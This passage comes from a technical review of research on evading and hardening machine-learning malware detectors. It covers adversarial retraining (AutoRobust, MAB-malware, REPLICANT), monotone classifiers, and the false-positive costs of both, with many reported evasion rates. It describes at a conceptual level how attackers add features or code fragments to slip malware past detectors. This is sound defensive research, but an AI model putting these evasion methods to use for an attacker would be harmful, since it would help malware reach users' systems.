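*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports the oldest of the three experiments. Its method, AutoRobust, hardens a detector used in a well-known commercial antivirus product. The detector reads sandbox reports instead of lists of imports. The researchers ran 26,200 Windows programs for 150 seconds each. Of these, 8,600 were benign and 17,600 were malware from three families. Each report lists the files, registry keys, commands, API functions and other system resources that the program used, with about 1,000 entries on average.

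The attacker may add entries of any kind. It may also replace any entry except an API function, for example by changing a file's name, but it can't delete entries outright. Replacement goes beyond an addition-only attack because the original entry disappears from the report. The attacker can make up to 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report, enough to double or triple an average report's length. It also has full access to the detector, including a tool that shows which entries matter most to the verdict.

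In each of 15 rounds, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained new attackers from scratch against the current detector. The researchers added the reports these attackers altered to those from earlier rounds, then trained the detector for one epoch on a mix of original and altered reports. The table gives evasion rates on reports kept aside for testing. For comparison, it includes a detector trained on data altered by an ordinary gradient-based attack.

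| Detector's task | Changes allowed | No adversarial training | Gradient-based training | AutoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell malware from benign programs | 1,000 | 73.8% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Tell malware from benign programs | 2,000 | 80.2% | 71.8% | 1.6% |
| Identify the malware family | 1,000 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Identify the malware family | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 100% to about 0%. Only the model that identifies families started at about 100%. The ordinary malware detector started at 74% to 80%, so the improvement was still very large. Gradient-based training hardly helped, probably because it covers many changes that no real report could contain and misses those the attacker makes.

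Hardening did not reduce the malware detector's accuracy on unaltered reports, which was 99.0% before and 99.1% after, though the hardened model had also trained for 15 more epochs. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues give no false-positive rate. If the test reports have the same mix of malware and benign programs as the whole collection, the hardened model's false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.7%. The task was also easier than a real product's, since the detector only had to recognise three malware families.

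In AutoRobust, attackers from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, but new ones could still find ways past it. A defender therefore has to train the attacker again before measuring robustness, because detecting the output of an old attacker or a frozen generator proves little. For their final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained a new attacker for longer, on reports that neither the detector nor any earlier attacker had used. They included only malware that the detector classified correctly before the attack.

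They also state the argument mathematically. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 1 if it evades the detector and 0 if it doesn't, so that its average reward is its evasion rate. If the best possible policy earns an average of 0.02, the detector withstands every attack from this capability set on 98% of samples. In practice, training may not find the best policy, so the 0.0% in the table is the evasion rate of one trained attacker, and the true worst case could be higher. RAD's bound has the same weakness.

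Retraining also changed which evidence the detector used. At first, the detector relied mostly on files to tell malware from benign programs, according to the explanation tool. Registry keys and API functions later became more important. In the model that identifies families, API functions became the most important entries. They are the only entries the attacker can't replace, so the detector seems to have moved towards evidence that the attacker can't remove.

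### One retraining against an accumulated loop

Jurečková and colleagues compared a single retraining with repeated rounds. Their attacker, MAB-malware, can add content to Windows files, but it can also rename parts of a file, blank out some fields and rewrite code without changing what the code does. Once a file gets past the detector, MAB-malware undoes any unnecessary edits.

Jurečková and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of three malware families, using 250 malware samples and 250 benign programs per family. Their repeated retraining is essentially RAD, which keeps all earlier adversarial examples, except that a trial-and-error search replaces the ideal attacker.

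After training, they attacked each forest again using test malware. The evasion rates were as follows.

| Family | Ordinary forest | Retrained once | Accumulated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0.00% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0.00% |

A single retraining was almost enough against Mokes but barely helped against DCRat, so a defender who had tested only Mokes would have badly overestimated its effect. Repeated retraining worked for all three families, but the percentages imply that each test used only about 50 malware samples. With no evasions in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. The 1.89% for Strab is one file out of 53.

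The number of queries the attacker needed per successful evasion also rose.

| Family | Ordinary forest | Retrained once | Accumulated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 16 | 932 | no evasions |
| Strab | 31 | 80 | 3,118 |
| DCRat | 16 | 60 | no evasions |

Jurečková and colleagues describe the increase in queries as up to two orders of magnitude. The figure of 3,118 queries for Strab comes from the only file that evaded detection, so it is a poor guide to the number usually needed. For DCRat, retraining once nearly quadrupled the number of queries to 60, which is still very few.

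Jurečková and colleagues report how many new adversarial examples the attacker made from the training malware, but not the evasion rates on test malware for each round.

| Round | Mokes | Strab | DCRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 128 | 155 |
| 2 | 139 | 118 | 155 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 155 |
| 4 | 4 | 99 | – |
| 5 | – | 1 | – |

For DCRat, the first two retrainings on adversarial examples did not change the number of new ones the attacker found, but the third stopped the attack completely. A defender who gave up after two would have concluded that retraining doesn't work. For Strab, the attacker found only 25 new examples in the third round but 99 in the fourth, so a defender who looked only at the third could have thought the attack was nearly over. A low count in one round is therefore weak evidence that later counts will stay low.

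Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at 100% for Mokes, and rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat. However, each test set had only about 50 benign programs, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of about 2%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the forests achieve the 1% or 0.1% rate that practical detectors need.

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender reached an approximate Nash equilibrium. But they didn't try any attack except MAB-malware on the hardened forests, so their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that MAB-malware could find almost no more ways to evade them. They chose malware families on which the attack had worked well, which makes the defence's success more impressive.

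### REPLICANT

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three experiments, and the closest to MalGAN in the changes it allows. The attacker can only add code fragments taken from benign Android apps. Each fragment brings a small group of features with it, so the attacker can't choose features one at a time, as MalGAN's generator can. In the retraining experiments, the detectors used 10,000 features and the attacker had 3,143 fragments.

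McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors on apps from a collection of 224,965 published between 2021 and 2024, about 10% of them malware. Two detectors were linear, a support vector machine (SVM) and SecSVM, which is an SVM that limits the size of each weight. The others were a random forest and four neural networks called DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and DRMD. They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds and two training years.

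Before any retraining, a version of REPLICANT that received only the detector's verdicts evaded detection 98.8% of the time within 20 queries, after being trained on a similar detector with the same features. For retraining, McFadden and colleagues used a version that received the detector's score and was rewarded whenever an added fragment lowered it.

In each of the 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues train a new attacker from scratch. They collect every adversarial example it produces while learning, remove duplicates, add the rest to the detector's training set and retrain the detector. An attacker that is still learning tries many combinations, so these examples include more ways of evading the detector than a fully trained attacker would produce.

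To test whether this matters, they ran the same procedure with APG, a greedy attack that adds fragments starting with those that most affect the detector's decision. APG always makes the same choices for the same sample and detector, so its examples cover only a small part of what the attacker could do. The table shows each attack's evasion rate after 15 rounds against detectors trained on examples from one attack or the other.

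| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
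| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples also protected most detectors against APG, but training on APG's examples protected much less against REPLICANT. REPLICANT evaded the random forest trained on APG's examples 77.4% of the time. Testing with APG alone would have missed this weakness, because APG's evasion rate against the same detector was only 7.8%.

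The averages do not show some failures. APG still evaded HCC about half the time, whichever attack had supplied the training examples. The plain SVM did not improve after 15 rounds against APG. For a detector trained on REPLICANT, only APG's strategy is new, because both attacks add the same code fragments.

All these rates cover only malware that every detector caught before the attack, so an evasion rate of 9.9% doesn't mean that a hardened detector catches 90% of all malware. This restriction makes the comparison fair but leaves out most new malware. Across three feature lists, ordinary detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 and 86.6% of the malware from 2023.

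### Why the attacker needs more training each round

As a detector improves, an attacker with the same amount of training finds fewer ways past it. The defender then has few new examples to learn from, even if many evasions remain possible. To address this, McFadden and colleagues doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, and compared the number of new adversarial examples with and without the increase.

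| Round | Constant training | Training doubled every five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,776 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1,717 |
| 6 | 865 | 1,998 |
| 10 | 134 | 541 |
| 11 | 88 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 82 | 221 |

The exchange between attacker and detectors seems to have almost settled by round 10 when the amount of training per round stayed constant. Doubling the attacker's training raised its output from 541 new examples in round 10 to 3,444 in round 11, even though the detectors had by then trained on far more examples. The earlier decline was therefore partly due to the attacker having too little training, and a weak attacker like this can trigger RAD's stopping rule too early.

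The same doubt applies to the 221 examples in round 15, because the experiment ended there and nobody knows what another doubling would have found.

### What robustness cost on unaltered apps

McFadden and colleagues measured performance on unaltered apps with the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. In the first month after training, the mean F1 was 80.4 for ordinary detectors, 74.8 after retraining with REPLICANT and 77.3 after retraining with APG. Most of the loss came from three detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8, DRMD from 76.8 to 65.9 and the plain SVM from 81.7 to 73.7. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, and DeepDrebin gained slightly.

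The F1 score doesn't separate false alarms from missed malware. Vendors would need to know which increased, because a fall of a few points could come mostly from false alarms.

Over three years, the order reversed, and detectors retrained with REPLICANT had a higher mean F1 (29.5) than ordinary ones (26.7). McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered samples helped the detectors recognise later malware. Both scores are very low, so detectors still need continual updating with new apps.

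### Attackers with new capabilities

The most serious weakness appeared when the attacker gained new code fragments. McFadden and colleagues ran all 15 rounds with half of the fragments and then attacked the hardened detectors. With only those fragments, REPLICANT's mean evasion rate was 8.7%. The researchers then added back the other half in steps of 10% of the full set, and the evasion rate reached 91.3% when all the fragments were available.

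For detectors trained on APG's examples, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Varied training examples therefore still helped, but only slightly once the attacker had the full set.

The detectors had mostly learned to ignore the effects of particular fragments. The new fragments bring features that were probably never added to malware in the training data, so the detectors could still treat those features as signs of a benign app. Retraining against a strong attacker doesn't fix this if that attacker can't make the changes that a real one will.

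### Frozen and newly trained attackers

In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors over three years, using attackers with fixed policies. With access to the detector's scores, these attackers had an average evasion rate of 99.9% against ordinary detectors and 0.1% against hardened ones. Newly trained attackers reached 9.9% in the main test. The roughly hundredfold difference between 0.1% and 9.9% may not be due to retraining the attacker alone, because the two figures come from different tests.

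The 0.1% and 9.9% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.1% is an average of monthly results over three years, while the 9.9% comes from a single test on malware from two years. The difference is in the expected direction, but its size could partly reflect the different malware and averaging methods. A proper comparison would run frozen and newly trained attackers against the same detector on the same malware.

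The three-year test is still useful for comparing defences. Each month, McFadden and colleagues updated some of the hardened detectors with 400 newly labelled, unaltered apps. This kept the detectors current, but the frozen attackers' average evasion rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When each update also included new adversarial examples, the rate was only 0.6%, though a newly trained attacker might well do better.

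### Why MalGAN's ten rounds ended differently

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Hu and Tan | Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Jurečková and colleagues | McFadden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | MalGAN's generator | Reinforcement learning | Trial-and-error search | Reinforcement learning |
| Allowed changes | Add any of 160 features | Add entries, replace most kinds | Edit files | Add code fragments |
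| Detector | Random forest | Part of a commercial product | Random forest | Seven types |
| Earlier examples kept | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evasion at the end | 100% | 0% to 1.6% | 0% to 1.9% | 9.9% on average |

The type of detector can't be the whole explanation. Random forests did badly against MalGAN but very well in both 2026 experiments, and REPLICANT's lowest evasion rate was against a random forest.

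All three successful experiments kept earlier examples, which is a more likely reason for their success. A detector trained only on recent data can forget what it learned before. *MADAR* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this by bringing back old malware after a detector has been updated with only new samples. *Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) reports a similar problem in detectors of false data in power grids. A detector trained on all earlier attackers did better than detectors retrained on one attacker after another. However, the attacks were so alike that much of the test data had effectively appeared in training.

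Forgetting may also depend on the detector. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) found that model architecture was critical to the success of adversarial training in experiments on Android malware. Bostani and colleagues suggest that linear detectors may lose what they learned from one adversarial example when they adjust to the next, because they are less flexible than nonlinear ones. A random forest is nonlinear, so it should be able to fit old and new examples together if the defender keeps the old ones.

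But keeping earlier examples isn't enough to stop the attacker. Jurečková and colleagues kept them all, and the attacker still succeeded on the same number of DCRat samples three times in a row. REPLICANT still evaded detectors 62.4% of the time after they had been trained on APG's examples for 15 rounds, with all earlier examples kept. So Hu and Tan could have gotten their result even if they kept earlier examples. No malware experiment has tested how much earlier examples matter by running the same attack with and without them.

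The evidence for variety is stronger, because McFadden and colleagues compared two sources of training examples using the same detectors, code fragments and number of rounds. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, since they don't report how many examples APG produced. MalGAN's examples may have lacked variety too, since Hu and Tan appear to have retrained the forest on the output of a finished generator. That would help explain why the generator got past the forest again so quickly. A defender could easily test this by saving the generator's output from every epoch and from several seeds.

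A tight limit on the number of changes can't explain all the cases where retraining worked. AutoRobust's attacker could make 1,000 or 2,000 changes to a report with about 1,000 entries and still failed almost completely. In REPLICANT, the number of fragments also mattered little when the attacker and defender used the same ones. Evasion ended at 8.7% with half of the fragments and 9.9% with all of them. It reached 91.3% only when the attacker had fragments missing from the defender's training. MalGAN could add the same 160 features in every round, so new capabilities don't explain its success.

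The kind of change an attacker can make may matter more than the number of changes. MalGAN can add any combination of features, including one that gives malware exactly the same vector as a benign program. REPLICANT has to add whole fragments with every feature that comes with them, including any that make the app look more suspicious. It may therefore be unable to produce some combinations that would evade the detector.

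A larger feature set could help either the defender or the attacker. If a benign program uses 120 of MalGAN's 160 functions, any malware that uses only functions from those 120 can copy the program's feature vector by adding the rest. With 10,000 features, malware is more likely to have at least one that no benign app shares, and an addition-only attacker can't remove it. But more features also give the attacker more to add. Bostani and colleagues argue that a smaller feature set can leave fewer weak spots for adversarial training to cover.

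McFadden and colleagues attacked ordinary detectors with different numbers of features. An attacker that had practised on a similar detector evaded those with 10,000 features 98.8% of the time and those with 379 features 92.5% of the time. The number of features may not explain this difference, because the two sets also contain different kinds of features. The researchers ran the 15 rounds of retraining only with 10,000 features, so how the number of features affects retraining remains untested.

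The attackers in the successful experiments may also have missed evasions that a generator would find. The generators of Hoang and colleagues and of Trung and colleagues still got most altered malware past retrained detectors. But those generators attacked different detectors, and nobody has trained MalGAN against a detector hardened with REPLICANT. Running MalGAN and REPLICANT on the same hardened random forest, first with code fragments only and then with free choice of features, would show whether the attacker or the allowed changes explain the different results.

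## Choosing a detector that added features cannot evade

Retraining teaches a detector to catch additions that an attacker has already tried. A defender can instead choose a detector whose malware score never falls when a program gains a feature. Such a detector is called monotone. In symbols,

x ≤ x̄ implies f(x) ≤ f(x̄),

where f is the score and x ≤ x̄ means that x̄ has every feature that x has.

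MalGAN's generator evades a detector by adding features that lower the malware score, but adding features never lowers a monotone detector's score. If a malware sample x scores at or above the threshold, so does every vector in S(x), the set an addition-only attacker can reach. This holds for any generator, after any number of rounds, even if the attacker knows every weight. The evasion rate therefore can't exceed the share of malware that the detector missed before the attack.

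Training is also simpler, because the defender needs only unaltered programs. Adding features never lowers the score, so it cannot increase the loss on a malware sample. The inner maximum in the min-max objective therefore equals the ordinary loss.

### How to build a monotone detector

Adding features cannot lower a program's score in logistic regression if every feature's weight is zero or above. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) ensures this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. In the linear example with weights +4, −1.5, −1.5 and −2, this would give 1000 and 1111 the same sum of 3, so adding the last three features would achieve nothing. Features common in benign programs still help set the constant during training, but they no longer lower any program's score.

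A neural network needs non-negative weights in every layer, and activation functions that never decrease, to guarantee that adding features cannot lower its score. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the output layer gives it a weight of +1. Adding feature 2 to a program with feature 1 then lowers the score from 1 to 0, even though the output weight is positive. Fleshman and colleagues write that it is enough to constrain the last layer and its inputs, although they constrained every layer in practice. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested the weaker constraint on the Android detector DeepDrebin, and the greedy attack APG still evaded it every time.

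Boosted trees add up the scores of many small decision trees. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used a constraint built into XGBoost. Whenever a tree splits on a feature, the branch for programs with the feature can't score lower than the branch for programs without it. XGBoost passes limits down the tree so that later splits can't reverse this order.

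Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, scores an app in four steps:

1. A general text model turns the name of each feature into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 non-negative numbers.
3. MalSets takes the largest value in each of the 200 positions across all the app's features.
4. It adds up these 200 values with non-negative weights.

The network in step 2 may use negative weights because it processes each feature separately, so a new feature can't change the numbers computed for the others. It can't cancel them out either, because only the largest value is kept. MalSets can also process feature names that first appear after training, which matters because 85% of the distinct names in the test period were absent from the training year.

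### The false positives that no detector can avoid

To catch every version of a malware sample that an attacker can make by adding features, a detector must flag every vector that contains the sample's original features. Some of those vectors may belong to benign programs. If malware has the vector 1000 and a benign program has 1110, the attacker can add features 2 and 3 to give the malware the same vector as the benign program, so the detector must flag both or neither. More retraining, a larger network or a different type of detector can't change this.

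Suppose a detector catches certain malware samples no matter what features an attacker adds to them. Its false-positive rate is then at least the share of benign programs that contain all the features of at least one of those samples. Catching every version of a sample with only a few common imports may cause many false positives, because many benign programs also contain those imports. The defender may have to let some versions of that sample through to keep the false-positive rate low.

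Using more features can reduce the overlap. Herzog and colleagues report a share of malware that falls from 32% with 10,000 features to 14% with 100,000 and 3% with every feature name. Their description is brief, but this appears to be the malware whose features all occur together in some benign app. These figures do not give the minimum false-positive rate, which depends on how many benign apps contain those features.

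### Why a monotone detector is enough

Any detector can be turned into a monotone one that catches the same malware in every version, with no more false positives. Let F be the set of vectors that the original detector flags. The new detector flags a vector v only if F contains v and every vector that an attacker can make from v by adding features. This has three consequences:

- The new detector flags nothing that the original passed, so it has no additional false positives.
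- It is monotone. If it flags v, it also flags any v̄ with more features, because everything an attacker can make from v̄ can also be made from v.
- If the original detector caught every version of a malware sample, the new one does too.

For example, suppose the original detector flags every program with feature 1 or feature 4, except the benign program 1110. It flags 11 of the 16 possible vectors. The new detector does not flag 1000, 1100 or 1010, because an attacker can turn each into 1110 by adding features. It still flags the eight vectors with feature 4.

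The new detector misses the unaltered malware 1000, which the original detector caught. But an attacker could already hide this sample from the original detector by adding features 2 and 3. The conversion therefore loses only malware that an attacker could have hidden by adding features. This can still be a serious loss if most malware authors never try to hide their samples this way.

The argument doesn't give a practical way to convert a detector, because most programs have far too many versions to check. A monotone detector trained on real data may also do much worse than the best one possible.

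*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves a related result for attackers who can do more than add features. Any detector that withstands a given set of changes can be rewritten as a transformation of its features followed by a monotone classifier. However, the proof builds the transformation from the robust detector's scores, so a defender would already need that detector.

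### The cost in detection and false alarms

Incer and colleagues measured how much less malware a monotone detector catches than an ordinary one, using over 1.1 million Windows programs that the scanning service VirusTotal had examined between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, they trained both kinds of detector on earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while the ordinary one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the five dates.

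Part of this gap may come from the choice of features. The ordinary detector used about 200,000 features, but the monotone one used about 100,000, because Incer and colleagues removed features that an attacker could change too easily. They did not test an ordinary detector on the smaller set, so it is unknown how much of the gap the monotone constraint causes.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tested the same kind of Android network that Grosse and colleagues had attacked. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) used logs of program behavior in a sandbox at the antivirus company Kaspersky. The table compares both papers' results with those of Fleshman and colleagues. AUC is the probability that a random malware sample scores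 higher than a random benign program.

| Study | Measure, without an attack | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouzemtchenko | False-positive rate | 0.21% | 0.75% |
| Kouzemtchenko | Malware missed | 6.29% | 6.29% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, raw bytes | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, byte sequences | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Chistyakov and colleagues | AUC | 0.999998 | 0.987 to 0.994 |

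Small differences in such measures can mean many more errors. At the error rates in Kouzemtchenko's test, a million benign apps would produce about 7,500 false alarms with the monotone network, compared with 2,100 with the ordinary one. With Chistyakov and colleagues' best monotone model, a benign program outscores malware in about 6,200 of every million pairs, compared with 2 for the ordinary model. In Fleshman and colleagues' tests, most of the loss was in missed malware, and the detection rate of their raw-bytes model fell from 97.2% to 88.8%.

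Grosse and colleagues' attack succeeded on 96.7% of malware against Kouzemtchenko's ordinary network and 0% against the monotone one. Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them, hoping to recover some accuracy, but the best network trained this way did worse than the strictly monotone one on every measure. This may be because a small negative weight can still have a large effect if a later layer multiplies it by a large positive one.

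Kouzemtchenko's results also show that a test without a guarantee can be misleading. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened predictions, hid the gradients that the attack needed but did not remove the weakness. The attack's measured success rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.8%, but 95.3% of the adversarial examples made against the unprotected network also evaded a distilled one.

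A monotone detector still needs retraining as malware changes. Incer and colleagues' detector from March 2013 caught 44.3% of the malware in the June 2014 test, with 4.6% false positives. One trained on data up to June 2014 caught 57.2%, with 1.1% false positives.

Monotone scores also help antivirus products stop malware while it is running. A log of a program's actions only grows, so the program's score can never fall as it runs, and the product can stop it as soon as the score crosses the threshold. In one ransomware sample, the score from Chistyakov and colleagues' model crossed the threshold after about 350 recorded events, when some files were still unencrypted.

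### Choosing features that can only rise

The guarantee also depends on the features, because an attacker can still evade a monotone detector if adding something to the program lowers a feature's value. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of the byte histogram in the EMBER features, which records the proportion of each byte value. Adding other bytes lowers a byte value's proportion without removing any of the original bytes.

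Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malware samples per detector, limiting each attack to 60 seconds. With EMBER features, a monotone network withstood all the attacks on 71.5% of samples and monotone boosted trees on 73.5%. The ordinary versions did better, at 82.0% and 75.0%. The researchers then kept only features that had never fallen in a collection of example attacks. After that, no attack evaded the monotone trees, but their AUC dropped from 92.7% to 86.7%. An ordinary random forest with features selected the same way also withstood every attack, and its AUC was 95.2%. Choosing better features may therefore have mattered more than the monotone constraint in this test, although the forest has no guarantee against other attacks.

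Incer and colleagues redesigned many of their features so that an attacker could only raise them:

- A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is benign, so they recorded its absence instead. An attacker can remove a signature but should not be able to get one.
- They replaced counts of file operations with yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files.
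- They dropped features based on sequences of API calls, because inserting a call can break up a sequence.

MalGAN's binary feature vectors avoid the sequence problem.

Fleshman and colleagues found a less obvious mistake in their monotone raw-bytes model. In theory, no attack should have succeeded against it, but 0.6% of files evaded it. The model filled the unused space after each file with a special padding value and had learned to score the padding as slightly malicious. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score.

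### Running a monotone detector beside an ordinary one

A defender can recover much of the lost detection by flagging a program if either a monotone or an ordinary detector flags it. In one of Incer and colleagues' tests, the monotone detector caught 55.9% of malware and the ordinary one 69.4%. Together they caught 72.9% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. Added features can't hide the 55.9% that the monotone detector caught, but they might hide the 17 percentage points that only the ordinary one caught. To keep false positives near 1%, each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would need alone.

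Microsoft adopted the idea in its antivirus product. In a July 2019 post, *New machine learning model sifts through the good to unearth the bad in evasive malware*, the company cites Incer and colleagues and reports that it deployed its first monotone logistic regression models in late 2018. By the time of the post it had three, one of which blocked malware that no other model caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The company says its monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so it runs both. In July 2025 Microsoft's product documentation still listed monotone models among its cloud defences.

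The post gives no false-positive rates, and its figure of 200,000 devices can't be converted into a detection rate. It is also unclear whether the product as a whole is monotone. Microsoft uses another classifier to combine its models' results, and that classifier could let benign verdicts from ordinary models outweigh a monotone model's warning. Flagging every file that the monotone model flags would keep that model's guarantee.

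Microsoft's experience also casts doubt on one of Incer and colleagues' assumptions about signatures. Some malware authors have obtained trusted signing certificates by posing as legitimate businesses, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried a valid signature. Incer and colleagues accepted only signatures from well-known companies with no malware in their data, which makes it harder but not impossible for malware to carry an accepted signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates.

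### Monotone and retrained detectors under the same attack

Herzog and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with retraining. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. In the attacked version of the test, APG had full access to the detector and altered all new malware. The altered samples could then enter the training data. The table gives results for July 2022 to December 2024, and the evasion rates cover only malware that the detector caught before the attack.

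| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, under attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 80.7% |
| Boosted trees, monotone | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 55.4% |
| DeepDrebin, monotone | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 26.0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |

The monotone constraint reduced F1 by 65% for DeepDrebin and 37% for boosted trees, but only 20% for MalSets. One reason is that MalSets takes maximums instead of sums. In a sum without negative weights, a large benign app with many slightly suspicious features can score as high as malware. When Herzog and colleagues used sums in MalSets instead, its F1 fell from 38.4 to 36.3. All these scores are low and come from a single collection of apps.

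Under attack, MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, only slightly ahead of its unconstrained version at 36.7. The gap widened when the attacker kept adding fragments until the detector classified the sample as benign with enough confidence that it was not selected for labelling. The unconstrained version's score then fell to 30.3. That version scored only 2.3 against APG when its training data contained no altered samples, so a new attack could do a lot of damage before retraining helped.

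These scores give a rough estimate of when the constraint is worthwhile. Suppose attackers are active in only some months, and the defender wants the highest average monthly F1. If the unconstrained detector has not been trained on any of the attacks, MalSets does better once attackers are active in more than about 21% of months. If the unconstrained detector has already retrained on the attack, that threshold rises to about 85%.

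### Removed and hidden features

A monotone detector offers no guarantee if the attacker can remove or hide features. Packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents, which may hide the program's imported functions from the detector. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing to detectors that monitor the program as it runs. Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation from their tests, and call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. The attackers in AutoRobust and MAB-malware could replace or blank out some of the detector's input, and the guarantee would not cover those changes either.

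Hidden features are a particular problem because a monotone detector can't treat missing features as suspicious. If it flagged a program with an empty import table, it would have to flag every program with the same other features, regardless of imports. Incer and colleagues partly avoid this by adding a feature that records whether a scanning tool found signs of packing. Their detector can then treat packing as suspicious, but this would also raise the scores of benign packed programs.

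Monotone detectors are also open to poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that adding malicious features to benign training samples could make poisoning easier. The detector might learn to give those features less weight, and malware that relies on them could then evade detection without any added features.

### When limits on additions favour retraining

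If the attacker can add only a few features, a monotone detector may sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. Take malware 1000 and benign program 1110 again, but let the attacker add at most one feature. The malware then has four possible versions: 1000, 1100, 1010 and 1001. A monotone detector that catches 1000 must also flag 1110, but a non-monotone detector can flag all four versions and still pass 1110. Adding feature 3 to 1100 would change its verdict from malware to benign, but this attacker can't do that because getting from 1000 to 1110 takes two additions. If the attacker can add two features, no detector can catch every version of the malware and still pass 1110.

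The same is true of an attacker like REPLICANT, which has to add whole code fragments and may be unable to match a benign app exactly. The tradeoff between false alarms and missed malware is unavoidable only for benign programs that the attacker can imitate. A retrained detector can use the remaining evidence that a program is benign, which a monotone detector must ignore.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes a detector trained for limited changes of this kind. A PDF file is organised as a tree, and the attacker may insert or delete a small number of its branches. Changing even one branch can produce a huge number of versions, since the branch that holds a document's pages covers 1,195 features. The training method calculates an upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions instead of searching for adversarial examples. A detector trained this way reached 99.74% accuracy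 with 0.56% false positives. For an average of 92.27% of test malware across three kinds of change, the method could prove that the detector would catch every allowed version. The proof can cover deletions, unlike a monotone detector's guarantee.

Attackers who ignored the limits could still evade the PDF detector, though they needed up to 21 times as many changes as against other detectors. A defender should therefore rely on a limit only if something outside the attacker's control enforces it. The amount a real attacker chooses to add is not such a limit, because adding imports takes almost no effort. The defender also needs to train against everything the attacker can add. REPLICANT used new code fragments to evade retrained detectors, but those fragments could not have hidden malware that a monotone detector already caught.

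## Checking whether the results apply to real programs and deployed detectors

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN on feature vectors, so their results apply to real malware only if an attacker can turn the vectors into working programs. They apply to real antivirus products only if the attacker has as much access as Hu and Tan assume.

### From a vector back to a program

An attacker who starts with a chosen feature vector has to find a working program that produces it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Feature extraction discards most of a program, so no formula can reverse it. A given vector may match many programs, or none that work.

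Some altered feature vectors can't match any real program. For example, if a detector has one feature for each imported function and another for the total number of imports, an attack that adds three functions without raising the total produces an impossible combination. This is less of a problem for MalGAN, whose 160 yes-or-no features include no totals. But if the features come from a log of the program's run instead of its import table, adding a feature requires the program to call the function, which could change what the program does.

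Adding one feature to a program often adds others. A function call needs valid parameters and may depend on further code, which can add more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these additions side-effect features. If x is the malware's feature vector, δ the change the attacker wants and η the side effects, the detector scores x + δ + η instead of x + δ.

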